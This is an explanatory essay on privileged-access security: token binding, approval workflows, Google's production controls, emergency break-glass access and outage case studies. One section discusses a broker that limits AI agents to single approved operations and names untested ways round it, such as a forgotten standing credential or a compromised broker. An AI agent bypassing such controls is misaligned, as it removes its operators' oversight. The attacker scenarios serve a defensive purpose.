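A relay attacker gets in by using the credential before its owner does. He builds a copy of the company's login page and lures the administrator to it. She types her password and current code, and his software passes both to the real server within seconds. Because the code is still unused, the server accepts it. M'Raihi and colleagues acknowledge in the time-based specification that a third party who sees an unused code can use it within its time window.

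If the administrator then enters the same code on the real page, the server rejects it. She will probably assume that she mistyped it, especially if she uses a product like SecureAuth's, which shows the same message for a reused code as for a wrong one. SecureAuth does log the two differently, and her company should investigate entries for reused codes because the earlier, successful login may have been the thief's.

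### Binding a credential to a key

An SSH certificate is useless to a thief without the matching private key. DPoP, a standard by Fett and colleagues, gives OAuth tokens the same protection. The client creates a pair of keys and, when it requests a token, proves that it holds the private one. The login server then ties the token to the public key. With every later request, the client sends a signed proof that contains the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The receiving server verifies the signature and compares these details with the request.

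A thief who has only the token cannot produce a proof. If he also captures a proof, he can replay it only with the same method, at the same address and for a short time, preferably seconds or minutes. A server can block such replays by recording the identifiers it has seen, but Fett and colleagues note that this may not be feasible when several servers share an address and have no common record.

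The binding also has to begin early enough, because a relay attacker who has a password and a six-digit code can log in from his own machine and receive a token tied to his own key. DPoP lets an application specify its key before it receives an authorisation code, so a thief cannot redeem that code with a different key. The company can protect the login itself with passkeys or hardware security keys. These sign a message that includes the site's address, so a signature made for the fake page fails on the real one.

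Malware on the administrator's device can get around key binding even if it cannot copy the key, by having the device sign new proofs while the client is online. A dishonest user can also prepare proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs with future dates on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose.

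DPoP proofs do not cover the body of a request, so a proof for a request to the retailer's refund service does not fix the amount of the refund. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the amount in transit, which does not help if the client is compromised.

### Binding a credential to one exact operation

A safer alternative to a root shell is a credential that authorises one operation with specified arguments. He and Yu propose such a design for cloud systems that AI agents operate, although it could also work for people. Under their proposal, an agent can change production systems only through the Sovereign Execution Broker and never holds a credential for those systems itself.

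In their example, an agent wants to open port 443 on a firewall to a certain range of network addresses. A separate admission service assesses the proposal and signs a certificate. The certificate specifies the operation, its target and its arguments, and includes a single-use value called a nonce. It also records the validity period, the policy version, the state of the system at the time of approval and the current value of a company-wide revocation counter. When the agent asks the broker to carry out the change, the broker checks that:

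- the admission service's signature is genuine;
- the request matches the certificate, including the arguments;
- the certificate is within its validity period;
- the policy has not changed since approval;
- nobody has advanced the revocation counter;
- the firewall has not changed by more than the permitted amount;
- nobody has used the nonce before;
- the cloud platform, or a proxy in front of it, can enforce every limit in the certificate.

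The broker reserves the nonce, obtains a temporary credential, makes the change and signs a record of the outcome. An operator can cancel all outstanding certificates by advancing the counter, without distributing a revocation list. In He and Yu's tests, the broker took up to 5.2 seconds to start refusing the cancelled certificates. Advancing the counter also cancels harmless certificates, so their holders must apply again.

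The certificate is single-use, but the AWS credential the broker obtains works repeatedly for its 15-minute life. AWS can restrict it to one type of operation on one firewall but cannot always restrict the arguments, such as the port number, so the proxy has to check those. A thief who extracted the credential from the broker might therefore be able to open other ports. For Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, He and Yu report using 60-second tokens. Standard Kubernetes rejects requests for tokens that last less than ten minutes, and He and Yu do not explain the discrepancy.

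He and Yu ran 5,000 trials of each configuration and found that the broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 to an AWS firewall change. The paper's conclusion instead gives 195 milliseconds for AWS. The paper also gives two figures for obtaining an AWS credential, 46.7 and 105.2 milliseconds, and the difference between them almost exactly accounts for the discrepancy. The higher figures are probably left over from an earlier round of measurements. Either delay would hardly matter for a firewall change.

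The evaluation also included 1,000 cases of each of nine attacks and faults, including replayed nonces, altered arguments and outdated policies, and the broker rejected all of them. This shows that the checks work as written, but the designers tested their own prototype and have not yet released the code they promised. They simulated the network failures and database crashes. None of the nine scenarios involved an agent bypassing the broker with a forgotten permanent credential or an attacker taking over the broker, and the accompanying proof assumes that neither happens. The evaluation also left out the admission service, so it did not measure how often that service would approve a harmful change, which the broker would then carry out.

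The check for changes since approval can also block legitimate work. When no change was allowed, it rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload, and each of those would need a new approval.

He and Yu recommend the design for risky, infrequent operations. At the retailer, these might include deleting a backup, exporting the customer table or giving someone a new role. The administrator can state the exact command for each of these beforehand. When she investigates a database slowdown, however, each query depends on the result of the last, so she cannot list them in advance. For that work, the retailer could give her a short read-only session and require a separate single-use certificate for any change.

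## Requesting and approving access

A person or a program must decide whether to give an administrator access before time limits and single-use rules can restrict what she does with it. If that person or program approves an intruder's request, the intruder gets a new, valid credential that will pass every expiry and replay check.

### One request from start to end

On Tuesday afternoon, customers complain that the retailer's order page takes a minute to load, so the administrator wants to look at the production database. Her company uses Privileged Identity Management, a Microsoft Entra ID feature that switches eligible roles on and off. It covers Entra's own roles, roles on Azure cloud resources such as databases, and group membership.

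A user can request a privileged database role only if someone has already made her eligible for it. Eligibility can and should have an end date. Otherwise, she could still request the role after moving to marketing.

She chooses the role and duration in her request, gives a reason and enters a work order number. Microsoft lets a company cap the duration at anything from one to 24 hours. The cap is set for each role, so a trainee and a senior engineer who are eligible for the same role have the same cap. For Azure roles, the settings also vary by resource. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* warns that settings on a subscription, a large container for cloud resources, do not carry over to the resource groups inside it. If the retailer sets strict rules only on the subscription, someone who is eligible for a role on the database's own resource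 group may be able to activate it under looser rules.

She then has to prove her identity again, although the ordinary setting may not prompt her if she passed a second identity check earlier in the session. Malware on her laptop could therefore use her morning login to make the request. A stricter option forces her to authenticate at every activation. Dirteam's *What's New in Entra in April 2026* (2026) lists it among the features that became generally available that month. The option still leaves a ten-minute window in which she, or malware, can activate further roles without another check. Activation also does not tie the role to a device, so she can activate it on a managed laptop and use it from her own unless the retailer also restricts the devices that eligible staff may use.

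The request goes to the approvers. For Entra roles, Microsoft gives them 24 hours to respond, and a company cannot change this limit. If none of them responds in time, the requester must ask again. Every approver receives an email, and the first to approve or deny the request decides it and gives a reason. Neither the requester nor a program can approve the request.

If an approver agrees, the service activates the role for the two hours the user requested and then removes it. The user can give up the role early, and a senior administrator can revoke it if they think the user should not have it.

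### Checking the work order

Entra does not check the work order number against any ticketing system, so a request with an invented number such as 12345 still goes ahead. The sample request in Microsoft's guide for approvers is for five and a half hours, with "test" as the reason and the work order fields left empty. The sample approval gives "Trusted User" as the reason. These are placeholders for programmers, but a busy approver could easily give the same reason when approving a colleague's request.

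A useful check would confirm in the ticketing system that the order is open, belongs to this administrator and concerns this database. Barrett and colleagues suggest tightening such checks in stages for customer service staff. At first, any employee with an open ticket can see customer records. Later, the employee can see only the records of the customer named in the ticket, for a limited time and with that customer's agreement.

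Google applies similar checks to its own staff. According to Google Cloud, software evaluates the ticket, the employee's role and the context before an employee can see a cloud customer's data, and may then require a colleague's approval. Customers can also require their own approval, although Google's engineers can proceed without it during an outage. For its more sensitive services, Google requires the stated reason to refer to an ongoing production emergency.

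An administrator who can open work orders can create the justification for her own access, and so can a thief using her account. The retailer should therefore give more weight to a work order from another source, such as a customer or a monitoring system. Even a genuine work order shows only that there is work to do. Investigating the slow order page justifies reading query statistics but not exporting the customer table, yet the database role allows both.

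### Who decides

| Who decides | What this can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software, by fixed rules | Requests with no valid work order, or for too long or too much | A thief's request passes if it fits the rules |
| The requester's manager | Work that she has no business reason to do | The manager may not understand the system |
| A peer | Commands that look wrong to someone who does the same job | Colleagues do each other favours |
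| Two people besides the requester | A request that one dishonest or careless approver would let through | Longer waits, and each may rely on the other |

Two-person approval means the system does not act until a second authorised person agrees. The requester counts as the first person, and either a manager or a peer can be the second. Google calls access "unilateral" if someone can get it without such agreement.

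Microsoft's product can require a second person to approve a request, but that person does not need to hold any role, so a company could appoint someone with no database experience. Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise, states that the product cannot require two approvers. If the retailer lists five approvers, any one of them can approve a request alone. A separate Microsoft product for bundles of access rights supports approval in stages. It also lets approvers withdraw an approval later, according to Microsoft's *Approve or deny access requests in entitlement management*.

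The retailer can use different approval methods for different requests. Software could approve short read-only sessions with a valid work order, and a peer could approve changes. For an export of the customer table, the retailer might also want approval from someone outside the database team.

### Approving a person for an hour, or one command

When a colleague approves an administrator's request to use a database role for an hour, he is vouching for her. He can judge whether her reason is plausible, but he does not know which commands she will run, and she may not know yet either. His approval covers anything the role lets her do in that hour, including deleting the wrong table by mistake.

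Suppose she instead asks him to approve one command:

```
DELETE FROM baskets WHERE last_used < '2025-10-01';
```

The approver can now ask whether the date is right and whether anyone still needs the old shopping baskets. An intruder on the requester's laptop would also need the approver to authorise this command, whereas an hour's access would let the intruder run anything. Barrett and colleagues say approvers can be much more confident about what they are authorising when the operation is narrow, and that broad approval is valuable mainly for very unusual work with no defined procedure.

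The system must run exactly what the approver approved. If he approves "run cleanup.sh" and the requester can still edit the file, she can make it do almost anything. The system can prevent this by storing a hash of the script with the approval and checking that the script still matches it just before running it.

Approving every command separately would not suit the investigation of the slow order page, because each of perhaps 30 queries would interrupt a colleague. Most of these queries only read statistics, so the company needs a way to allow harmless commands and stop dangerous ones.

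### Google's Zero Touch Prod

Zero Touch Prod is Google's set of principles and tools for changing production systems. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, it requires every change to come from automation, pass a software check in advance or go through a recorded emergency mechanism.

Google gives each automated system authority over only the resources it manages. Before making a change, critical systems check with a safety service, which can block the shutdown of anything that still receives user traffic. This would stop an engineer who mistypes a cluster's name from shutting down a cluster in use. The service can also prevent several systems from rebooting too many machines at once, and it can freeze all changes during an outage. Rate limits spread a change over time, so that people can notice a faulty script before it damages every machine.

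Google also had its job control system verify that software came from peer-reviewed source code. But an engineer acting alone could still switch off a service or restore an old version with a known security hole. Google therefore placed safe proxies between its engineers and production. A safe proxy runs approved operations for a user, who never gets a direct login.

Google gives the example of an engineer who wants to stop a running job. She types the usual command with the proxy's name in front of it. The proxy logs the request and checks that she belongs to the group of administrators. Because stopping a job is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a separate group of lead administrators. It then runs the command and returns the output to her. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies, since engineers could otherwise bypass the proxy.

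Engineers can run some commands without approval. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (text from June 2024) gives listing resource use as an example of a safe command that an engineer can run alone. Turning down a service and reading or deleting data require a second person.

Google lists several drawbacks of the proxies. They need maintenance, their rules can contain errors, and engineers may resent them. If a proxy fails, everyone who depends on it loses the access it provides, so Google runs several copies. An attacker might also take over the proxy. Google responds that requests never run under the proxy's own role, but this is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who controls the proxy might be able to forge the identity of a privileged caller.

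In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) describe how their team at Google chooses among these methods. They automate most changes. Where they can't, they use a tool that guides a person through the task, such as a test that requires someone to press a physical button. If no tool fits, an engineer sends a peer the exact command and a justification. If the peer approves, the engineer can run that command once. The team changes a few of its credentials this way because automating the job would save only a couple of hours a year. They use emergency access only as a last resort.

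### The "No Persons" controls

Google now calls its controls on administrators' access No Persons, or NoPe. They remove people's permanent membership of production roles, the identities under which Google's services run. An engineer who is eligible for a role must request temporary membership, which usually lasts less than a day. Each request needs a business justification and another person's approval. Google periodically reviews these requests to identify new tools that would make them unnecessary.

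The strictest version applies to the most security-critical services, which Google calls foundational services. Nobody can access them alone, even in an emergency. The one exception is for when Google locks itself out of its own systems. For that case, it keeps SSH keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything anyone does with them.

Google once administered its machines through SSH, but most of its staff no longer have shell access to production. Teams with predictable tasks use interfaces that offer only a few functions. Teams that cannot predict their commands send each one to a proxy run by a security team, which examines the command's arguments and justification. If the team's written procedures do not cover a failure, a colleague must approve the command. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure still open shells, but they need approval each time.

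Several large systems at Google, including its Spanner database, use the highest levels of NoPe, but Google says that individual services may need more time to reach them. Other companies are behind Google. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a 2024 conference talk, observes that engineers often end up working in production daily, even at companies with strong security programmes.

### The results Google has published

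Google's two accounts of its 13% estimate for preventable outages differ in scope. In their talk, Czapiński and Wolafka apply it to outages "in scope" for the programme, while Google's account of safe proxies applies it to all the outages that Google evaluated. The talk's narrower wording is the safer reading because the talk also describes the method. In either version, the figure reflects reviewers' judgement of what would have helped in past outages, not a measured fall in outages after the change.

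Beekley and Bird report that after their team began to enforce the policy, its manual production access fell by half compared with the year before, and nobody on the team had standing access to production that they could use alone. By manual access they mean commands that a peer had to approve. They caution that they speak only for their own teams. They also give no starting number, so the fall could have been from ten commands to five or from 1,000 to 500, which would mean much more.

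Google Cloud calls temporary grants for its most sensitive roles "exceedingly rare" but again gives no number. None of these accounts shows what share of requests approvers refuse, how long approval normally takes, or whether an approver has ever stopped a dishonest employee. Google probably has some relevant figures, because Czapiński and Wolafka recommend counting both refusals by the safety checks and non-emergency uses of emergency procedures.

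### When a second approver adds security

A second approver helps only if he is independent of the requester, knows enough to judge the request and is willing to refuse it.

Two honest colleagues may not be independent if one attacker controls both their computers. Barrett and colleagues point out that staff at a large organisation often use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so someone who can break into one can probably break into several. They recommend requiring both a colleague's approval and the requester's own confirmation on a hardened phone. The colleague's approval protects against a single compromised workstation and against a dishonest requester, who would simply confirm the request on the phone. The phone confirmation adds protection against an attacker who has compromised many workstations.

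Microsoft does not require approvers to hold a role, which creates a further risk. If a company requires hardware security keys only for accounts that can hold privileged roles, an approver's account could have weaker protection, even though a thief who steals it can approve requests.

Approvers' willingness to refuse requests depends on the workplace. An engineer may not dare to reject a request from her manager, or from a senior colleague standing at her desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, and having someone else re-examine some or all of the approvals. They conclude that the system is "of little value" if people cannot say no.

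### Twenty approvers and one accomplice

Suppose a dishonest engineer wants to copy the customer table. Of the 20 colleagues who can approve her request, 19 would refuse and one is her accomplice.

If she can choose her approver, she chooses the accomplice and succeeds every time. If the system picks one of the 20 approvers at random, her chance is 5%. But she can try again, and if the system makes a new random choice each time, her chance of succeeding at least once in *k* requests is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is about 64% for 20 requests.

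On average she would fail 19 times before she succeeded, which should be easy to notice. But if she can see who has been picked, she can withdraw the request before an honest colleague reads it. A company that records only approved requests will then see a single, properly approved one, so it also has to record withdrawn, expired and refused requests. If three failed requests trigger an investigation, her chance of reaching the accomplice first falls to about 14%. The system could also send every repeat of a request to the same approver, which would keep her chance at 5% however often she tried.

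Microsoft's product notifies all 20 approvers instead of picking one at random, and the first to answer decides. The engineer can tell her accomplice when to expect the email, so he will usually answer first. Her chance of approval is then close to what it would be if she chose him herself. The other 19 receive a notice of his decision, but by then she has the role.

If each request required two randomly chosen approvers, a single accomplice could not approve one alone. With two accomplices among the 20 approvers, the system would pick both an average of once in 190 requests, so the engineer would have about a 10% chance of getting both at least once in 20 requests. If each request needed only one approver, she would have an 88% chance of getting one of the two accomplices at least once in 20 requests.

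Inattention can let through more bad requests than collusion. Suppose the system picks one approver at random from 20 people, one of whom is an accomplice, and the 19 honest approvers unknowingly approve half of the bad requests they see. A bad request then succeeds 52.5% of the time, and the accomplice accounts for only five of those percentage points. Even if the honest approvers miss only one bad request in ten, the total is 14.5%, and their mistakes account for 9.5 points of it.

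The retailer has only four database administrators, so a dishonest one has three possible approvers. If one of the three is her accomplice, choosing the approver at random gives her a 33% chance of getting the accomplice on the first attempt. A small team would gain more from bringing in an approver from another department than from random choice.

### Fatigue, delay and approvers who cannot judge

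People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Google has responded to a related complaint about Access Approval, a service that lets its cloud customers approve access to their data by Google's staff. Harrison (2025), in *Introducing audit-only mode for Access Transparency*, writes that customers' administrators frequently had to review access to sensitive and harmless data alike, which could add to their workload. Google now offers a mode in which customers check the logs and can demand approval for later access. This saves effort, but the first access has already taken place by the time anyone objects, so the mode suits harmless data better than customer records.

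Microsoft's *Azure AD Privileged Identity Management approval workflows is now available* (2018) announced that approvers could handle requests "individually or in bulk". Bulk approval is convenient, but someone who approves ten requests together is unlikely to have thought about each of them.

A better remedy is to send approvers fewer requests. If 45 of the 50 requests in a week are for read-only sessions that software can check, people need to read only five. Neither Google nor Microsoft gives a refusal rate in its descriptions of these systems, and such a rate would be hard to interpret. Approvers who accept 99% of requests may be careless, or their colleagues may ask only for what they need. A company can measure attention more directly by occasionally submitting a request that approvers ought to refuse and counting how many refuse it.

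Delay is a more serious objection for a small company. If 50 engineers each wait ten minutes for approval once a week, the company loses more than eight hours of work a week. Beekley and Bird say peer approval "takes a minute", but they give no measurements and are describing an incident at Google, where a peer is on hand. At three in the morning, the retailer's other three administrators are probably asleep. The retailer can reduce delays by approving planned maintenance a day ahead and letting software approve read-only sessions, but it will still need a way to get access in an emergency.

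Some approvers cannot judge the work they are asked to approve. A manager who has never used a database, for example, learns little from reading a deletion command. It helps to choose approvers who are peers of the requester and to show them what a command will do, such as how many rows it will delete. But even experts overlook mistakes, especially omissions.

In May 2024 the Australian pension fund UniSuper (2024) and Google Cloud announced that a mistake in setting up the fund's private cloud had led to its deletion. According to Google Cloud, its operators had followed internal control protocols during the setup in early 2023, but had left one parameter blank in an internal tool. A second person might well have missed the blank too, but a tool that could not run until the field was filled in would have prevented the omission.

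## Emergency access when normal controls are down

A company needs emergency access, a recorded route around the normal controls, for urgent cases when nobody can approve a request. For example, a retailer's order page might stop working at three in the morning, and the administrator might need the production database role when none of her three colleagues is answering the phone to approve it. Emergency access is often called "break-glass" access, after fire alarms behind a glass panel.

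How much the route has to bypass depends on what has failed.

| What has failed | How she can still get in | What she bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is available to approve | She logs in as usual and activates the role herself, with a written reason | Approval |
| The identity provider, the service that checks logins | A separate account or key that the server accepts on its own | Approval and the normal login |
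| The access broker or safe proxy | A direct login to the server | Approval and any checks on individual commands |
| The company network | A separate management network, or a trip to the data centre | Possibly all of these |

Companies use "break glass" for different rows of this table. Barrett and colleagues define it as a mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely, although they also suggest broad two-person approval as a form of it. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, uses the term more loosely. In its *Code Orange* (2025), a plan that followed two large outages, certain people can raise their own privileges to deal with a severe incident. A company should check which failures its own emergency route can survive, because people can't approve their own access if they can't log in.

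Fast routine access differs from emergency access because every normal control still applies, even when software approves an administrator's read-only session in two seconds.

An administrator account left behind by a former employee can have exactly the same settings as an emergency account. Microsoft recommends that emergency accounts hold Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra ID, permanently and without activation, and that companies exempt them from sign-in restrictions. Unlike a forgotten account, an emergency account has someone who looks after it, tests it and receives an alert when anyone uses it. If nobody at a company knows who last tested such an account, the company should treat it as forgotten.

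### Who holds the key, and where

Barrett and colleagues would restrict emergency access to the team responsible for keeping the service running. At the retailer, that means the four database administrators. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that belong to no individual, with credentials that several administrators can reach. A shared account's login record does not identify who used it, so the retailer also needs a record of who opened the safe. Microsoft accepts individual emergency accounts as an alternative. These make people more accountable and let them work remotely, but they give the retailer a larger number of powerful credentials to guard.

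Microsoft suggests keeping emergency credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations. They must not expire, and no automatic clean-up should remove them for lack of use. This is the opposite of the usual advice on privileged credentials, because emergency credentials have to work whenever they are needed.

Google's emergency route around its normal network access rules works only from "panic rooms" with additional physical security, although its internal network normally gives a computer no extra trust for being in a company building. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the irony of relying on location in an emergency. The restriction stops a remote thief from using a stolen emergency credential, but an engineer at home has to travel to a panic room before she can start work.

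Microsoft now requires multi-factor authentication for emergency accounts, so a password kept in an envelope is no longer enough on its own. It accepts either a passkey, such as one on a hardware security key, or a certificate. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, the rule covers emergency accounts in the Azure, Entra and Intune administration portals. Microsoft enforces it separately from Conditional Access, the feature customers use to set their own sign-in rules, so exempting an account from those rules does not exempt it from Microsoft's requirement.

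The same requirement may affect scripts. According to the technology blog post *Microsoft’s passwordless-by-default shift* on trackr.live, Microsoft extended the rule on 1 October 2025 to changes made through command-line tools and programming interfaces, and let customers postpone it until July 2026. A company whose old recovery script signs in with a password should test whether the script can still make changes.

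### Dependency loops

An emergency route fails if it depends on the system it is supposed to repair. Suppose the retailer keeps its emergency database password in an online password vault that staff log in to through Entra ID. When Entra is unavailable, the administrator can't log in to the vault to get the password needed to get around Entra.

To find such loops, the company can list everything the route requires, then everything those things require, and continue until it reaches items that work on their own. A hardware key in a safe, for example, may depend on the company network if the electronic lock on the room checks badges over it. The key may also depend on the vault if the only person with the safe's combination stores it there.

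Microsoft advises creating emergency accounts only in Entra, so that they still work if the company's own login servers fail. It also recommends that they use a different authentication method from the administrators' normal accounts. If administrators normally confirm logins by phone, for example, a mobile network failure would also block any emergency account that relied on phone confirmation. Any device needed to use the accounts should have two network connections that are unlikely to fail together.

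A circular approval requirement can also lock a company out when no equipment has failed. Microsoft describes an organisation in which everyone assigned to the two most powerful identity roles is only eligible to activate them, activation requires approval, and nobody has chosen approvers. The default approvers are people whose assignments to those roles are active, but there are none, so no one can approve an activation or change the setting. Entra's safeguard against removing the last active assignment should make this lockout rare, but Microsoft still gives it as a reason to have emergency accounts.

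These accounts still depend on Entra. If the whole service is down, the administrator can't sign in to them with the retailer's hardware key and needs a credential that the database server can check on its own. Microsoft recommends keeping emergency access to cloud services and emergency access to a company's own machines independent of each other.

### Alerts, scope and what happens afterwards

Microsoft's sample alert searches the sign-in log for the emergency accounts and notifies other administrators by email and text message if it finds any entries. The customer decides how often the search runs. If it runs every 15 minutes, an intruder may go unnoticed for up to 15 minutes, plus the time the log entry takes to arrive.

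Global Administrator is a very broad role for an emergency account, but a narrower role might not be able to restore access, because nobody can predict which setting will lock everyone out. Emergencies in a production database are easier to anticipate, so the retailer could create an emergency account that can restart the database, disconnect users and restore an earlier configuration, but cannot read customers' orders. This would also limit honest mistakes, which Barrett and colleagues consider more likely when broad emergency access skips the usual safety checks.

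After the emergency, the company has to make the emergency access route secure again. It should end any open sessions and replace any password that someone read. A hardware key can go back into the safe if nobody used the session to add another way of logging in. Microsoft recommends checking that no one has registered a personal phone or a password reset method on the account. The safe's combination should also be changed whenever someone who knows it leaves the company.

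Microsoft tells customers to review every use of emergency access, decide whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and check whether the person's actions fitted the purpose. At Google, a team might review the past week's emergency uses at its regular meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice if someone keeps opening a resource she doesn't need. They also notice when several people use emergency access for the same task, which usually means the task needs a safer tool.

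### Drills

Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff or the organisation's Entra subscriptions. Someone signs in with each emergency account and performs an administrative task, while others confirm that the alerts arrive and the list of authorised people is current.

If a fault appears at a random time between drills, the account stays broken for 45 days on average before anyone finds out. A second account protects against a lost key, but a single badly written sign-in rule can block both accounts. The retailer should therefore also test both accounts whenever it changes its sign-in rules, which takes only a few minutes.

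### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers were doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), someone ran a command to assess the backbone's capacity, and it accidentally disconnected every data centre. Facebook had a tool to stop such commands, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one.

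The disconnection then made Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, unreachable. The servers were still running, but they were designed to stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet if they could not reach the data centres, on the assumption that their own connection was faulty. When they all did so at once, nobody could find Facebook's servers by name.

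The engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network. The out-of-band network, a separate one for managing equipment when the main network fails, was down too. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages had also stopped working because they relied on DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them. Facebook had also designed the routers and other hardware there to be difficult to modify, even with physical access.

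Facebook considers better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. This tradeoff is reasonable for the locked doors and hardened routers, which protect the company all year. It does not justify the failure of the out-of-band network, which is meant to work when the main network doesn't. Facebook does not explain why the out-of-band network failed.

Facebook regularly practised losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, and credits these drills with helping it restart safely. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts in individual data centres, and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new failures. But Facebook had never practised losing the entire backbone, the failure that cut off its engineers. In its account, published the day after the outage, Facebook promised a full review and said it would look for ways to simulate such a loss, but it announced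 no specific change to the out-of-band network or to on-site access.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare secures its own infrastructure with the products it sells, including Access, which checks users' identities before they reach a company's internal applications. On 18 November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's network also affected Access.

Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that the fault began when Cloudflare changed database permissions so that it could apply them more precisely to individual users. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles customers' traffic, and the software crashed.

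Cloudflare Access relied on the same software, so most people who tried to log in through it saw an error page. Customers also had trouble reaching Cloudflare's dashboard, where they could have changed their settings. The dashboard's login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down.

People who had already logged in to Access kept their sessions, so shorter sessions would have locked more people out. Errors began at 11:28, and Cloudflare put a bypass in place for Access at 13:05, 97 minutes later. If sessions last two hours and begin at random times, only 19% of those open at 11:28 would still have been open at 13:05, compared with none if sessions last ten minutes.

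The bypass moved Access and the Workers KV storage service it depends on to an older version of the traffic software, where the fault did less harm. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Prince does not say how much of the delay came from blocked access and how much from misdiagnosis. The team at first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to fail at the same time.

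The list of planned improvements in Prince's account of the outage does not mention emergency access. Cloudflare had a second, shorter outage on 5 December, and two weeks later it made emergency access one of the three parts of *Code Orange*. The company acknowledged that in both outages its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed, and that circular dependencies had slowed the repair. It promised to remove those dependencies or provide quick ways around them, and to train staff more often.

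Five months before the November outage, a failure with a different cause had exposed the same dependence at Cloudflare. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes how the storage behind Workers KV failed, disrupting Access, Turnstile and parts of the dashboard for almost two and a half hours.

Cloudflare writes in its completion report that only a handful of people could previously use its emergency routes, and that the routes reached few tools. The company reviewed which tools its engineers need in an outage and built backup authorisation for 18 key services, with emergency scripts and proxies. After smaller exercises, more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. This was a serious effort, but Cloudflare does not report how many participants got in or how long it took, so it is not yet clear that the routes work under pressure.

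Cloudflare decided to give more people emergency access after finding that a very small group with few tools could not repair its network quickly. This seems to conflict with Google's advice to restrict such access tightly. Giving more people access creates more credentials to steal and more opportunities for mistakes. Scripts and proxies for particular services can reduce that risk if they allow less than a general administrator login.

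### Hospitals where the exception became routine

In the Facebook and Cloudflare cases, people could not get in. In hospitals, the login service and the network often still work, but a doctor may suddenly have to treat a patient whose record she has no normal permission to open. Many record systems therefore let clinicians authorise themselves by giving a reason, which bypasses only the permission rules.

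Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed access logs from a hospital's electronic patient record system that relied heavily on such exceptions. They found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Checking the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons were preset or uninformative.

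Software might be able to do some of the checking. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, tested machine-learning methods for finding malicious accesses, because self-authorisation produces too much varied data to judge easily by hand. They used simulated logs, so the results do not show how well the methods would work at a real hospital.

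When exceptions are as widespread as they were in the 2006 study, the normal permissions probably fail to cover ordinary work. Snooping on that scale is a less likely explanation. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log helped to identify what staff needed to be able to do without an exception. In a later doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad concludes that permissions should follow the process of caring for a patient, and that clinicians should still be able to bypass them in emergencies.

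Frequent use of emergency access makes abuse much harder to find. Suppose clinicians use it 10,000 times a month, and ten of those uses are improper. Reviewing all 10,000 at two minutes each would take 333 hours. If better routine permissions made 9,500 of the legitimate uses unnecessary, the review would take under 17 hours, and improper uses would make up 2% of the cases instead of 0.1%.

*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian student thesis, supports this argument with a simulation of a fictional hospital. It compared permissions based on a person's job with permissions based on decisions about a patient's care. Under the job-based system, a large hospital could not audit every exception, and checking even a few percent would have been a very large task. The thesis concludes that care-based permissions would probably improve matters, but a simulation is weaker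 evidence than real logs.

Later research found a similar pattern with medicine cabinets that have an override, which lets nurses take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the cabinets, describes frequent overrides in non-urgent cases. Possible causes include poor training, confusion about when the rules allow an override, and queues at the cabinet. Better permissions would not shorten a queue, so a company should ask why people use its emergency route before redesigning their access.

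If a retailer's administrator uses the emergency route every Sunday night because no approver is awake, she is probably not doing anything wrong. The company should let software approve her routine Sunday tasks so that people notice the next emergency alert.

### An attacker who creates the emergency

If emergency access opens whenever the normal checks are down, an attacker can get in by taking them down. Suppose a thief has an administrator's password and security key but cannot get a colleague's approval. If the system lets administrators approve their own requests when the approval service fails to respond, the thief only has to overload that service. A safer system denies access until someone presents a separate emergency credential, which the thief would also have to steal.

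An attacker who controls an administrator's laptop does not need the emergency credential. Normally he has to wait for her to open a privileged session, which may take weeks. If he causes an outage, she will probably log in within minutes, with more privileges than usual.

An outage can also lead companies to lower their defences. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that some Cloudflare customers temporarily routed their websites around Cloudflare during the November outage. Security experts warned that this may have exposed those sites to attacks that Cloudflare usually blocks.

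As one defence, the retailer could delay activation of its emergency account for 30 minutes after a request and message the four administrators, any of whom could cancel the request in that time. Unlike ordinary approval, this still grants access if everyone is asleep. If each administrator independently has a 50% chance of noticing the message, a thief gets through 6.25% of the time. If he has also disabled the messages, he gets through every time. The delay may also prolong every genuine emergency by half an hour.

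Alerts don't delay emergency access, but they only help staff respond after an intruder has gained access. They work worst during an outage the attacker has caused, because staff expect emergency logins then and may mistake the attacker's for a colleague's. Whoever receives an alert should call the person named in it, on a number the company already has, and confirm what that person is doing. The alert also has to be sent through a channel that still works during the outage.

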